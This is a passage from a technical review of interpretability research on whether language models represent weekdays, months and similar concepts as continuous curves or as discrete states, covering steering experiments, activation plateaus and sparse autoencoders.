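Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14 in the same way as an ordinary sum, and then converting 14 to February. If models represent months on a circle and add by rotating circles, the obvious method would have been to rotate August by half a turn instead.

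They reached this conclusion by copying activations between prompts, within the subspace that held the result. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from a question about months into an addition prompt produced the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Questions about months with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is September, so the copied activations held more than a position on a twelve-month circle.

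The timing also counts against rotation. The model combines the starting month and the interval in layer 18, but a circular probe could not reliably find the resulting month at that position until layers 22 to 25. In layer 18, Feucht and colleagues instead found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, for months, weekdays and hours alike. About 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons, 28 in total, perform most of the computation. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%.

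The model's mistakes also fit this account. Most errors within one cycle occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in two months after December. If the model used rotation, those questions would be no harder than others. When the model named the wrong month for a given number of months after October, the copied activation often still contained the correct sum. In those cases, the model failed to convert the sum to a month.

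This is compatible with the results of Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the starting day or month. Their edits showed that the model uses the circle to identify the day or month in the question, but not that it calculates by moving around the circle. Seven or twelve distinguishable points would be enough for the role that Feucht and colleagues leave to the circle at that stage. Feucht and colleagues analyse only one model and only questions that count forwards.

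### Why similar items form a circle

If the model does not need a circle to add months, something else must explain why it has one. One answer is that activations reflect how similar the values are. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat a feature as a set of values with a distance d between them. They assume that the cosine similarity of two activations, scaled to length 1, depends on d² when the values are close. For small d, the similarity is then about 1 − cd² for some constant c. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the distance between the activations is about

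√(2 − 2(1 − cd²)) = √(2c) × d

In this theory, a path through a feature's values becomes a path through activation space, with its length multiplied by a fixed factor. GPT-2's representations of the years of the twentieth century fit this theory well, since their order along the curve almost perfectly matched their true order. The theory also covers discrete features. In that case, m separate values become m separate points, and the theory does not imply that a model fills in the space between them.

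Seven items are enough to produce a circle. Suppose that each weekday has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the days next to it and 0 with the rest:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tue | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wed | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thu | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fri | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
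| Sat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sun | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the one above it, shifted by one place. The principal components of vectors with these similarities are the eigenvectors of the table, the lists of seven numbers that the table only stretches when it multiplies them. Number the days j from 0 to 6 and try the wave cos(2πkj/7), which completes k cycles per week. Multiplying it by the table adds half of each neighbour's value to the day's own value:

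cos(2πkj/7) + ½cos(2πk(j − 1)/7) + ½cos(2πk(j + 1)/7) = (1 + cos(2πk/7)) × cos(2πkj/7)

The cosine wave and the matching sine both keep their shape and are scaled by the same factor, which is 1.62 for k = 1, 0.78 for k = 2 and 0.10 for k = 3. The constant wave, k = 0, describes only the average of all seven days. The two largest principal components are therefore the cosine and sine with one cycle per week, which place day j at the angle 2πj/7 on a circle. The plane of this circle contains 65% of the variation between the days, and the faster waves bend the ring of days into further dimensions.

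Seven on-off neurons can produce exactly these similarities if each is active for two adjacent days. Monday is then (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)/√2 and Tuesday is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)/√2, with a dot product of 0.5. A plot of the first two principal components would still show the days in a perfect circle, even though nothing in this example is continuous.

Text contains similarities of this kind. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months appear near each other depends mostly on the interval between them. They worked out the consequences for word embeddings, which give each word a single vector based on such counts. The dot product of two vectors approximates

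log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of each word. If this depends only on the interval, the table of similarities for the months has shifted rows like the one for weekdays, and the months form a circle. Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve instead. In both cases slow waves have the largest amplitude, and faster ones add ripples. The predicted shapes closely matched those in word embeddings and large language models.

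Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the statistics of Wikipedia, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words also indicate the season. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including those of musical chords, and obtains the month circle from a group with just twelve elements.

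A shortage of dimensions can also contribute to circular representations. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders to compress lists of on-off values that recorded which of 10,000 words occurred in a passage. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle. The principal components of the twelve on-off month values in the raw data also formed a circle. This arrangement helps the autoencoder reconstruct correlated words. "December" lies near "Christmas", so its presence helps to reconstruct "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancel.

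In a smaller test with twelve cyclically correlated features, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each its own dimension. The months also lost their circular arrangement in larger autoencoders trained on text. Interference between features, which earlier work on superposition treated as harmful, can therefore give discrete features a smooth-looking arrangement.

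Prieto and colleagues distinguish such circles from those in networks trained on modular addition, where the numbers in the data are uncorrelated. Those networks store sines and cosines because their calculations use them. Keeping only these values in the embeddings preserved 94% accuracy, and removing them reduced it to 3%. The findings on base-10 addition suggest that Llama's month circle is closer to the first kind and its number circles are closer to the second.

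### Steering along a curve

The best evidence for continuity comes from moving activations along a curve and watching the output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues did this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), using layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B and questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each answer, they averaged the activations over all questions with that answer, then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, through the averages.

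The researchers fitted one curve to the model's activations and a second to its output distributions. When the right answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and some to Thursday and Saturday, so its output distributions also form a ring. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for ages. Using straight-line distances between activations instead of distances along the first curve gave correlations of 0.89 and 0.36.

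Wurgaft and colleagues next steered the model from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved probability to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Steering in a straight line made probability jump between non-adjacent days, which they call teleportation, and sometimes moved it to unrelated words. They measured how far the outputs along each path strayed from the curve of normal outputs.

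They also worked backwards. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without telling the search about the activation curve. The activations it found followed that curve better than a straight line did:

| | Straying, curve | Straying, straight line | R² with activation curve, search | R² with activation curve, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
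| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

These results show that the order of the values matters for the output, and that straight-line steering works poorly between distant values. They are weaker evidence about what lies between neighboring values, because the researchers drew both curves through averages for separate answers. The spline determines the path between Monday and Tuesday, and no natural activation has to lie on it.

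The on-off code with seven neurons would show the same contrast. Suppose the output depends on the dot product with each day's vector. A fraction t of the way along a straight line from Monday to Thursday, the dot products are 1 − t for Monday, (1 − t)/2 for Tuesday, t/2 for Wednesday and t for Thursday. Neither Tuesday nor Wednesday ever has the largest dot product, so the top answer jumps from Monday to Thursday at the halfway point. A path that goes through Tuesday and Wednesday makes each of the four days the top answer in order, with Monday and Tuesday tied at 0.75 halfway between them. Along this path, probability shifts smoothly between neighbouring days, although the code has only seven states.

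In another experiment, this time with a real model, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the points of a five-by-five grid and prompted the model with a random walk on it. The grid has only 25 discrete states, but steering along a fitted surface again moved probability smoothly from each word to its neighbours.

The case for continuity is stronger where the world is continuous. Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve for the car's position moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight line produced frames in which the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous. The training data contain cars at the intermediate positions, so one can compare the steered frames with real ones. This comparison isn't possible for a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, but one can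 still measure whether the output changes faster there than at the days themselves, as *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) does.

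## Testing for separate states by perturbing activations

If a network treats a variable such as the day of the week as discrete, moving an activation slightly away from the one for Monday should have almost no effect on later layers, and the response should switch abruptly somewhere on the way to Tuesday. If the network treats the variable as continuous, equal steps should have roughly equal effects all the way from Monday to Tuesday. Casey's theorem describes the discrete case for recurrent networks. A recurrent network that robustly implements a finite-state machine has a separate region of activations for each state. In a language model, researchers can look for such regions by changing activations and measuring the effect.

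### Measuring sensitivity

Let x be the activation at an early layer and y the activation at a late one. The Jacobian J is the table of slopes that connects them:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ

Each entry gives the rate at which one number in y changes as one number in x increases. A small change δ in x therefore changes y by about Jδ. The Frobenius norm combines all the entries into a single measure of sensitivity:

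‖J‖ = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²)

For a small step of length ε in a random direction in d dimensions, the average squared change in y is ε²‖J‖²/d. The sensitivity in one direction is ‖Jt‖, where t is the unit vector in that direction.

The direction of the perturbation matters when telling discrete variables from continuous ones. A network could represent a continuous variable on a curve and correct any error that pushes an activation off the curve. Its later layers would then respond to steps along the curve but not to steps off it. If the variable is discrete, they should also respond little to steps along the curve near each value.

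A toy example shows how several smooth layers can produce a sudden switch. Let 0 and 1 stand for two neighbouring values, and let each layer change a position x between them to 3x² − 2x³. The positions 0, ½ and 1 stay where they are, and all others move towards the nearer end:

| Layers passed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
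| Start at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The two starting points are 0.2 apart. One layer increases the distance only to 0.3, but five layers increase it to 0.94. A point that starts at 0.1 ends up almost exactly at 0. The same starting positions therefore look continuous after one layer and nearly discrete after five.

### Activation plateaus

In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated real activations from GPT-2 small, taken after the first layer, in random directions without changing their length. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started instead from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change as soon as the rotation started. They called the region of low sensitivity around a real activation an activation plateau.

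Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved in a straight line from one prompt's activation A to another's, B, again after the first layer. They measured how far the final activation moved:

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

Here F stands for the remaining layers, and α runs from 0 to 1. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The distance changed little near each prompt and rose sharply between them. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it rose almost evenly. Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions, while similar prompts probably share one.

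They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The curves were almost straight in untrained models, and were steeper after more training and in larger models. Stable regions therefore develop during training, unlike the clusters that Kolen found in a network with random weights. Most other model families gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the effect in GPT-2 Large to the MLPs. Holding the MLPs' outputs fixed along the path removed the plateaus completely, while doing the same for the attention heads made little difference. The Jacobian norms of the MLPs also rose sharply at the plateau boundaries. As in the toy example, the plateaus became flatter and their boundaries sharper as more layers separated the edit from the measurement.

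Barriers between activations seem to be common. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, drew circles through pairs of activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They measured how fast a later activation moved as the earlier one went around the circle. The speed rose to a peak between two activations from random pieces of text, but usually not between synthetic activations with similar statistics. The barrier was higher for a natural pair than for a synthetic one in 94% to over 99% of comparisons, depending on the model. A barrier between Monday and Tuesday could therefore be an example of the barriers between most natural activations, whatever they represent.

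### Error correction

Heimersheim and Mendel attributed plateaus to superposition. A network that computes with interfering features needs to suppress small errors. A random change to an activation spreads thinly over thousands of features, so the network can suppress it as noise. A change of the same size along a single feature's direction should be harder to suppress. Their first evidence for this prediction about single features came from moving activations towards other real activations, but Heimersheim later doubted that evidence because of problems with the baseline.

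Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested the prediction with pairs of candidate feature directions. They built most of these from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For each pair, they measured how far they could push an activation along either direction, or along a mixture, before the output changed by a set amount. They then fitted an exponent p to the formula

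(a/a₁)^p + (b/a₂)^p = 1

Here a₁ and a₂ are the distances needed along each direction alone, and a and b are the components of a mixed push along those directions. If both directions are equally sensitive, a push with equal components must be √2 × 2^(−1/p) times as long as a push along either one alone. This factor is 1 when p is 2, so the network is as sensitive to the mixture as to either direction alone. The factor approaches 1.41 as p grows, the limit in which each direction has its own independent threshold.

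| Directions in Gemma 2 9B | Median p |
|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 |
| Random | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 1.97 |

The directions from contrasting prompts also had exponents above 2 in five other models. The effect is small, since an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture has to go only about 5% further. However, the candidate directions may not match the model's features exactly, and a mismatch lowered the exponent in a toy network with known features. There, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

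An exponent above 2 is the more interesting result because of superposition. When p = 2, the response depends on a weighted sum of squares with at most as many independent terms as the activation has dimensions, so it cannot favour a much larger number of features over their mixtures.

A network that corrects errors can still represent a variable continuously. For example, it can ignore a feature below some threshold and use the feature's exact strength above it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention that plateaus could come from a mechanism that returns activations to a manifold, which could preserve a continuous variable along the manifold.

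### Seven steps around the weekday ring

Researchers who draw a curve through a model's activations for a concept often assume that every point on the curve corresponds to a meaningful value of that concept. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim call this the continuous manifold assumption. For weekdays, it requires that activations between those for different days occur on real inputs and affect the model as intermediate values would.

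Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. Like Wurgaft and colleagues, they fitted a smooth closed curve σ(u) through the average activations for the seven weekdays, here taken over 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". To steer a sentence about day s to a point u on the curve, they changed the activation a at the weekday to

x = a + σ(u) − cₛ

where cₛ is the average for day s. They made this edit at layer 2 and measured its effect at the full stop, mostly at layer 28. Weekdays accounted for only 2% of the next-word probability there, compared with 74% in the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used. A question whose answer must be a weekday could make the response look discrete by itself.

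The output changed much more slowly along the curve near each weekday than between weekdays, so the total change rose in seven steps. This difference grew from layer to layer.

Gupta and colleagues then computed the Jacobian at points on the ring, inside it and outside it. With μ as the centre of the ring and r as the distance from the centre relative to the curve, these points were

p(u, r) = μ + r(σ(u) − μ)

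The Frobenius norm had seven minima, one at each weekday. The areas of low sensitivity extended towards the centre and outwards beyond the ring, like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them:

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
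| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, perpendicular to the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The effect is strongest along the ring, the direction that matters most for whether the representation is discrete. The Frobenius norm barely reflects it, because the direction along the ring is only one of 4,096 dimensions in Llama. In GPT-2 XL, the effect is weak and appears only along the ring.

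### Time of day

Engels and colleagues suggested that a point between two weekdays in activation space could represent a time of day, after finding that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved activations towards the next day.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea with sentences that gave 22 different clock hours on each weekday. Later hours moved the activations towards the next day, but by at most 6.3°, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Neighbouring weekdays were 44° to 60° apart, so if the ring represented time continuously, with noon at each day's average, midnight would be 22° to 30° from that average.

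The model represented the hour mostly outside the plane of the weekday ring, which contained 0.2% of the variation between the average activations for different hours.

To test whether the small shift within the plane mattered, they used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An edit of the same size along the direction that separates late from early times, with its component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or, when reversed, 1.8 hours earlier. The model therefore uses the time of day to predict the hour, but the activation's position on the weekday ring has almost no effect on that prediction.

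### Uncertainty between two days

A point between two days could also represent uncertainty about which day is correct. This would fit the smooth shifts in probability that Wurgaft and colleagues found, and small transformers represent beliefs as positions between discrete states.

Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences that favoured one of two weekdays to different degrees, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They read the activation at the full stop in layer 28. As the sentences became more evenly balanced, the activations moved towards the centre along the spoke of one of the two days, rather than around the ring towards the other day.

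For pairs of days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. The angle from the nearest spoke stayed about the same, at roughly a fifth of the spacing between days. When the sentence favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of the activations lined up with that day's spoke.

The activations formed two clusters, in the directions of Monday and Wednesday. A simple mixture of the two days would instead lie at their midpoint, which on a regular heptagon is in Tuesday's direction at 62% of the radius. An average over both clusters could look like an intermediate value even though few individual activations had one.

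Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. For neighbouring days, though, the spokes are too close together to separate the clusters cleanly. The test also covers only the weekday plane, so the model could store the probabilities in other dimensions.

### Weekdays in ordinary text

The model might use the space between days for something that nobody thought to test. To look for such a use, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane and examined the rest at layer 28.

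Activations for a single weekday had a typical spread of 0.65 ring radii, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. This initially suggested that the activations filled the gaps between days, but the earlier words in an excerpt could have caused the spread by shifting all seven weekdays together, without moving them around the ring.

Gupta and colleagues separated these effects by replacing the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six. They then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This removes any shift that the days share but would leave a rotation in place, because a rotation moves days on opposite sides of the ring in opposite directions, so these movements cancel in the average.

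After the subtraction, the activations fell into seven clusters with a spread of only 0.23 ring radii. Different contexts therefore mostly moved or resized the whole ring and rarely rotated it. This is good evidence that ordinary contexts don't move a weekday into the space between days. It is weaker evidence of a general tendency toward discrete states, since every excerpt ended in one of seven words, so seven clusters are unsurprising.

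### Why steering near the output looks smooth

Gupta and colleagues also steered the model on the arithmetic questions from Wurgaft and colleagues, and the result depended on where they steered. Steering the answer position at layer 28 changed the output smoothly, while steering the weekday in the question at layer 2 again produced seven steps.

Layer 28 is close to the end of Llama's 32 layers, so few MLPs remain to sharpen a difference. An activation halfway between those for two days therefore leads fairly directly to a mixture of the two days' output scores. This resembles the toy example after one layer rather than five. A smooth response at layer 28 is weak evidence of how earlier layers treat the same variable.

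Editing the activations at the weekday in the question changes the starting day. This worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but had stopped working by layer 22. Editing them at the answer position changes the result of the calculation, and this never worked before layer 18. The smooth and step-like responses therefore belong to two stages of the calculation, and one model can have both.

The steps arise gradually in the layers above layer 2, so by the same argument they reflect how the network processes a weekday rather than the geometry of the activations at layer 2. One meaning of "discrete" given at the start is that later layers treat nearby activations alike and switch between clusters. The weekdays in Llama and Mistral largely fit this meaning, but the evidence for GPT-2 XL is much weaker.

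### Other explanations for the steps

The output vocabulary contains the seven day names, which could produce seven steps even if the rest of the network were smooth. Gupta and colleagues tested this by removing the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output distribution. The total change became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. The peaks also appeared in random sets of other tokens, and the tokens that followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekdays. The day names therefore strengthen the effect but do not fully explain it.

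The fitted curve is another possible cause, since the spline alone determines its route between the averages. If the model had a continuous path between Monday and Tuesday elsewhere, the fitted curve would miss it and pass through activations the model doesn't normally produce, where sensitivity tends to be high. The tests with times, uncertainty and ordinary text reduce this concern by checking for real activations between the days, but they cannot cover every possible input.

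Researchers also don't know what causes activation plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations that real inputs produce. This matters in practice because Finlayson and colleagues found barriers between unrelated activations. It would be useful to compare the weekday result with a ring drawn through seven unrelated words. If that ring showed equally strong steps, researchers could conclude little about weekdays in particular from the weekday result.

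Finally, the days of the week are already discrete in text, where there are seven names for them and no word for a day between Monday and Tuesday. A model may represent them as separate states and still represent other concepts continuously.

### Colour and temperature

Colour and temperature would make better tests because real inputs can supply the values in between. For temperature, one could fit a curve through the activations for 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees and then examine those for 30, 50 and 70. If the model represents temperature continuously, these should lie near the curve. Sensitivity along the curve should also be about the same at all of them, and steering from an early layer should change the output gradually.

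If the model instead sorts temperatures into categories such as cold and warm, sensitivity should be low within each category and high at the border between them, wherever the researcher placed the fitted points. Sensitivity that is lowest at exactly 20, 40, 60 and 80 would suggest that the fitted curve causes the effect. Researchers can make the same comparison with colour by checking whether sensitivity dips at red and orange even though the inputs include many shades between them.

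Nobody seems to have published this full test for either concept as of December 2026, and Gupta and colleagues leave colour to future work. The closest steering experiment is in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), which steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19 between average activations for different ranges of temperature and colour. With temperature prompts of the form "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside, which is", the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly. But the same method also gave smooth changes between Wednesday and Thursday, so it would not have revealed the steps that appear when the edit is at layer 2.

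*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) tested a vision-language model on pictures that changed gradually from yellow through orange to red. The model's representations of the intermediate colours lay along a straight line between those of yellow and red, as one would expect for a continuous variable. The experiment did not measure how later layers respond to small changes along that line.

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for categories in the distances between activations. In human perception, two sounds or colours on opposite sides of a category boundary can seem further apart than two equally different ones on the same side. Cacioli compared two formulas for the distance between the activations for numbers x and y:

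- continuous: |log x − log y|
- categorical: |log x − log y|, plus 1 if a boundary lies between x and y

In six language models, the categorical formula fitted better for a boundary at 10 or 100, where the number of digits changes. The activations for 9 and 10 were 1.4 to 2.3 times as far apart as those for other neighbouring numbers. Cacioli found no such effect for a boundary at 15.

For temperatures, where Cacioli put the boundary between cold and hot at about 22°C, the continuous formula fitted better on average in all six models. This is some evidence against a sharp division between cold and hot. However, the temperatures ran from −20 to 100°C, and changes in the number of digits across that range could hide a weak effect.

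Distances between activations also don't show how much the differences between them affect the model's output. In Llama 3 8B, Cacioli pushed activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. This changed the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger by 0.62 at layer 5, but by only 0.02 at layer 16, where the distances showed the boundary more clearly. A perturbation test for temperature should therefore cover several layers. It should also use only two-digit numbers, so that a jump at 10 or 100, where the number of digits changes, isn't mistaken for a boundary between temperature categories.

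## Sparse features and single neurons in language models

The seven steps around the weekday ring concern whether a represented value is discrete, but not how many neurons carry it. Othello-GPT's representation of the board was distributed across neurons but close to a local code when described in terms of directions. From about 2023, many researchers expected the same of large language models and searched for directions instead of studying neurons. In late 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

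### Why researchers left neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) therefore concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, even though they are the obvious unit to study because an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each one separately.

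Most neurons in language models also looked uninterpretable. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 points out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project to automatically explain neurons, which Cammarata had started, found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

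Superposition offered an explanation for why a neuron can respond to both cats and cars. If features outnumber neurons, the two might share a neuron only because few pictures contain both. If the grouping is that arbitrary, studying a neuron reveals little until one separates the features it mixes.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers usually try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of dictionary that recovered most of the board in the Othello and chess networks. Bhalla and colleagues write it as two steps:

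z = ReLU(xW)

x̂ = zD

The encoder W turns the activation x into a list of feature strengths z. The decoder D, whose rows are the dictionary's directions, turns these strengths back into an approximate activation x̂. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 numbers, so a dictionary eight times as large has 32,768 directions. Training adjusts W and D to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. R(z) penalizes active features. In the simplest design, it is the sum of their strengths. Every direction must have length 1, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

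The L1 penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. Suppose only one feature is present, with a true strength of 1. The loss for an estimate z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder's estimate is 0.9. Later designs avoid this problem. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, while JumpReLU leaves a strength unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

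All these designs assume that an activation is a sum of separate features, that most features are off at any moment, and that each feature has one fixed direction along which only its strength varies. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tests the last assumption on common language models. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers for four different tasks when applied at four different lengths, whereas adding more of a direction that stands for one concept should only strengthen that concept. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer for one task but whose sum steers for an unrelated one. These results show that later layers can respond to one direction very differently at different strengths, but not that a model's own features work this way, because Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects.

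A small reconstruction error can also be misleading. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when an autoencoder's output replaces the real activations at a single layer, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The damage looks small on a linear scale, but loss takes more compute to reduce the lower it gets, so an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

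Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses in a dead salmon to pictures of people. The chess autoencoders did far worse on an untrained network, but that comparison required a list of true facts, which ordinary text doesn't provide.

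### The geometry each design presumes

The encoder limits which activations can share a feature. In the simplest design, a feature is on when a weighted sum of the activation's entries is positive, so it is on for exactly the activations on one side of a flat boundary. In a TopK autoencoder without constant terms, doubling an activation doubles every feature's score and leaves their order unchanged, so the same k features stay on. Which features are on therefore depends only on the activation's direction, not its length. The small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues stored a symbol's position as a magnitude. For a single symbol, this kind of autoencoder would use the same features at every position and change only their strengths.

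Hindupur and colleagues argued in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that this is a general problem, because each autoencoder design finds concepts whose geometry matches its assumptions and may miss others. Bhalla and colleagues saw such biases around the weekday ring in Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled points from the three dimensions in which the weekdays vary most and coloured each point by its most active feature. The features were selective for particular days, but the borders between the coloured regions depended on the design, so at least part of any border between Tuesday and Wednesday comes from the autoencoder. TopK autoencoders divided the space by angle, and the simplest design divided it with flat boundaries.

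### Covering a curve with features

The same problem affects the number of features. Take activations spread evenly around the circle x = (cos θ, sin θ), and a dictionary of seven directions spaced equally around it. If only one feature may be on, the best choice is the nearest direction. At an angle φ from that direction, the best strength is cos φ and the remaining error is sin φ. Since φ is never more than 25.7°, the average squared error is about 6% of the squared length. The dictionary therefore explains about 94% of the squared length with seven features, each on for a seventh of the circle, although the circle has no natural divisions. A dictionary of 30 directions would explain 99.6% and divide the circle into 30 parts.

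If two features can be on at once, the seven directions reproduce the circle exactly, because every point is a positive combination of the two directions on either side of it. Sometimes two directions are enough. For example, if the circle's centre is at (2, 2), the activations are (2 + cos θ, 2 + sin θ). Both coordinates are always positive, so a feature along each axis stays on all the way round, with that coordinate as its strength.

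Bhalla and colleagues call a solution capture when a small, fixed group of features spans the whole curve, and tiling when different features cover different stretches of it. Tiling can be shattering, where the stretches barely overlap, or dilution, where many redundant features overlap and no small group accounts for the curve.

They also proved that an ideal sparse decoder captures a curve occupying k dimensions if k of the dictionary's directions span those dimensions, no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more, and the reconstruction error is small. The similarity limit is 1/3 for a circle in a plane and 1/11 for a six-dimensional curve like the one for character counts. A trained encoder may still fall short of the ideal decoder.

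To test the theory, they mixed known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space and trained TopK autoencoders with 512 directions. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four features were active at once. Those with fewer active features shattered the shapes, and those with more active features diluted them.

They then trained five sparse autoencoder designs on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The autoencoders had 8 or 16 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, with 64, 128 or 256 features active at once. They analysed only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they added features one at a time, each time choosing the feature that explained the most remaining variance. Averaged over concepts and designs, the explained variance levelled off only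 after they had added many more features than the number of dimensions the curve occupies, so the autoencoders had preserved the curves but spread each one over many features.

For calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some features that activate for years ending in a particular digit and others that indicate the decade. Each feature's strength rose and fell smoothly over its range. A sparse autoencoder also divides a circle into pieces when activations are spread evenly around it, so a feature for one decade or one weekday is weak evidence that the model has a separate state for it.

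When a concept is diluted, researchers need a way to find which features belong to it. Engels and colleagues had grouped features with similar directions. This can fail, because features that cover different stretches of a curve need not point the same way. Bhalla and colleagues compared it with four other measures, using the best three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Similarity of direction did not separate the three concepts, but how often features are on together did. So did an Ising model, a method from physics that describes each feature by sᵢ = 1 if it is on and −1 if it is off, and fits

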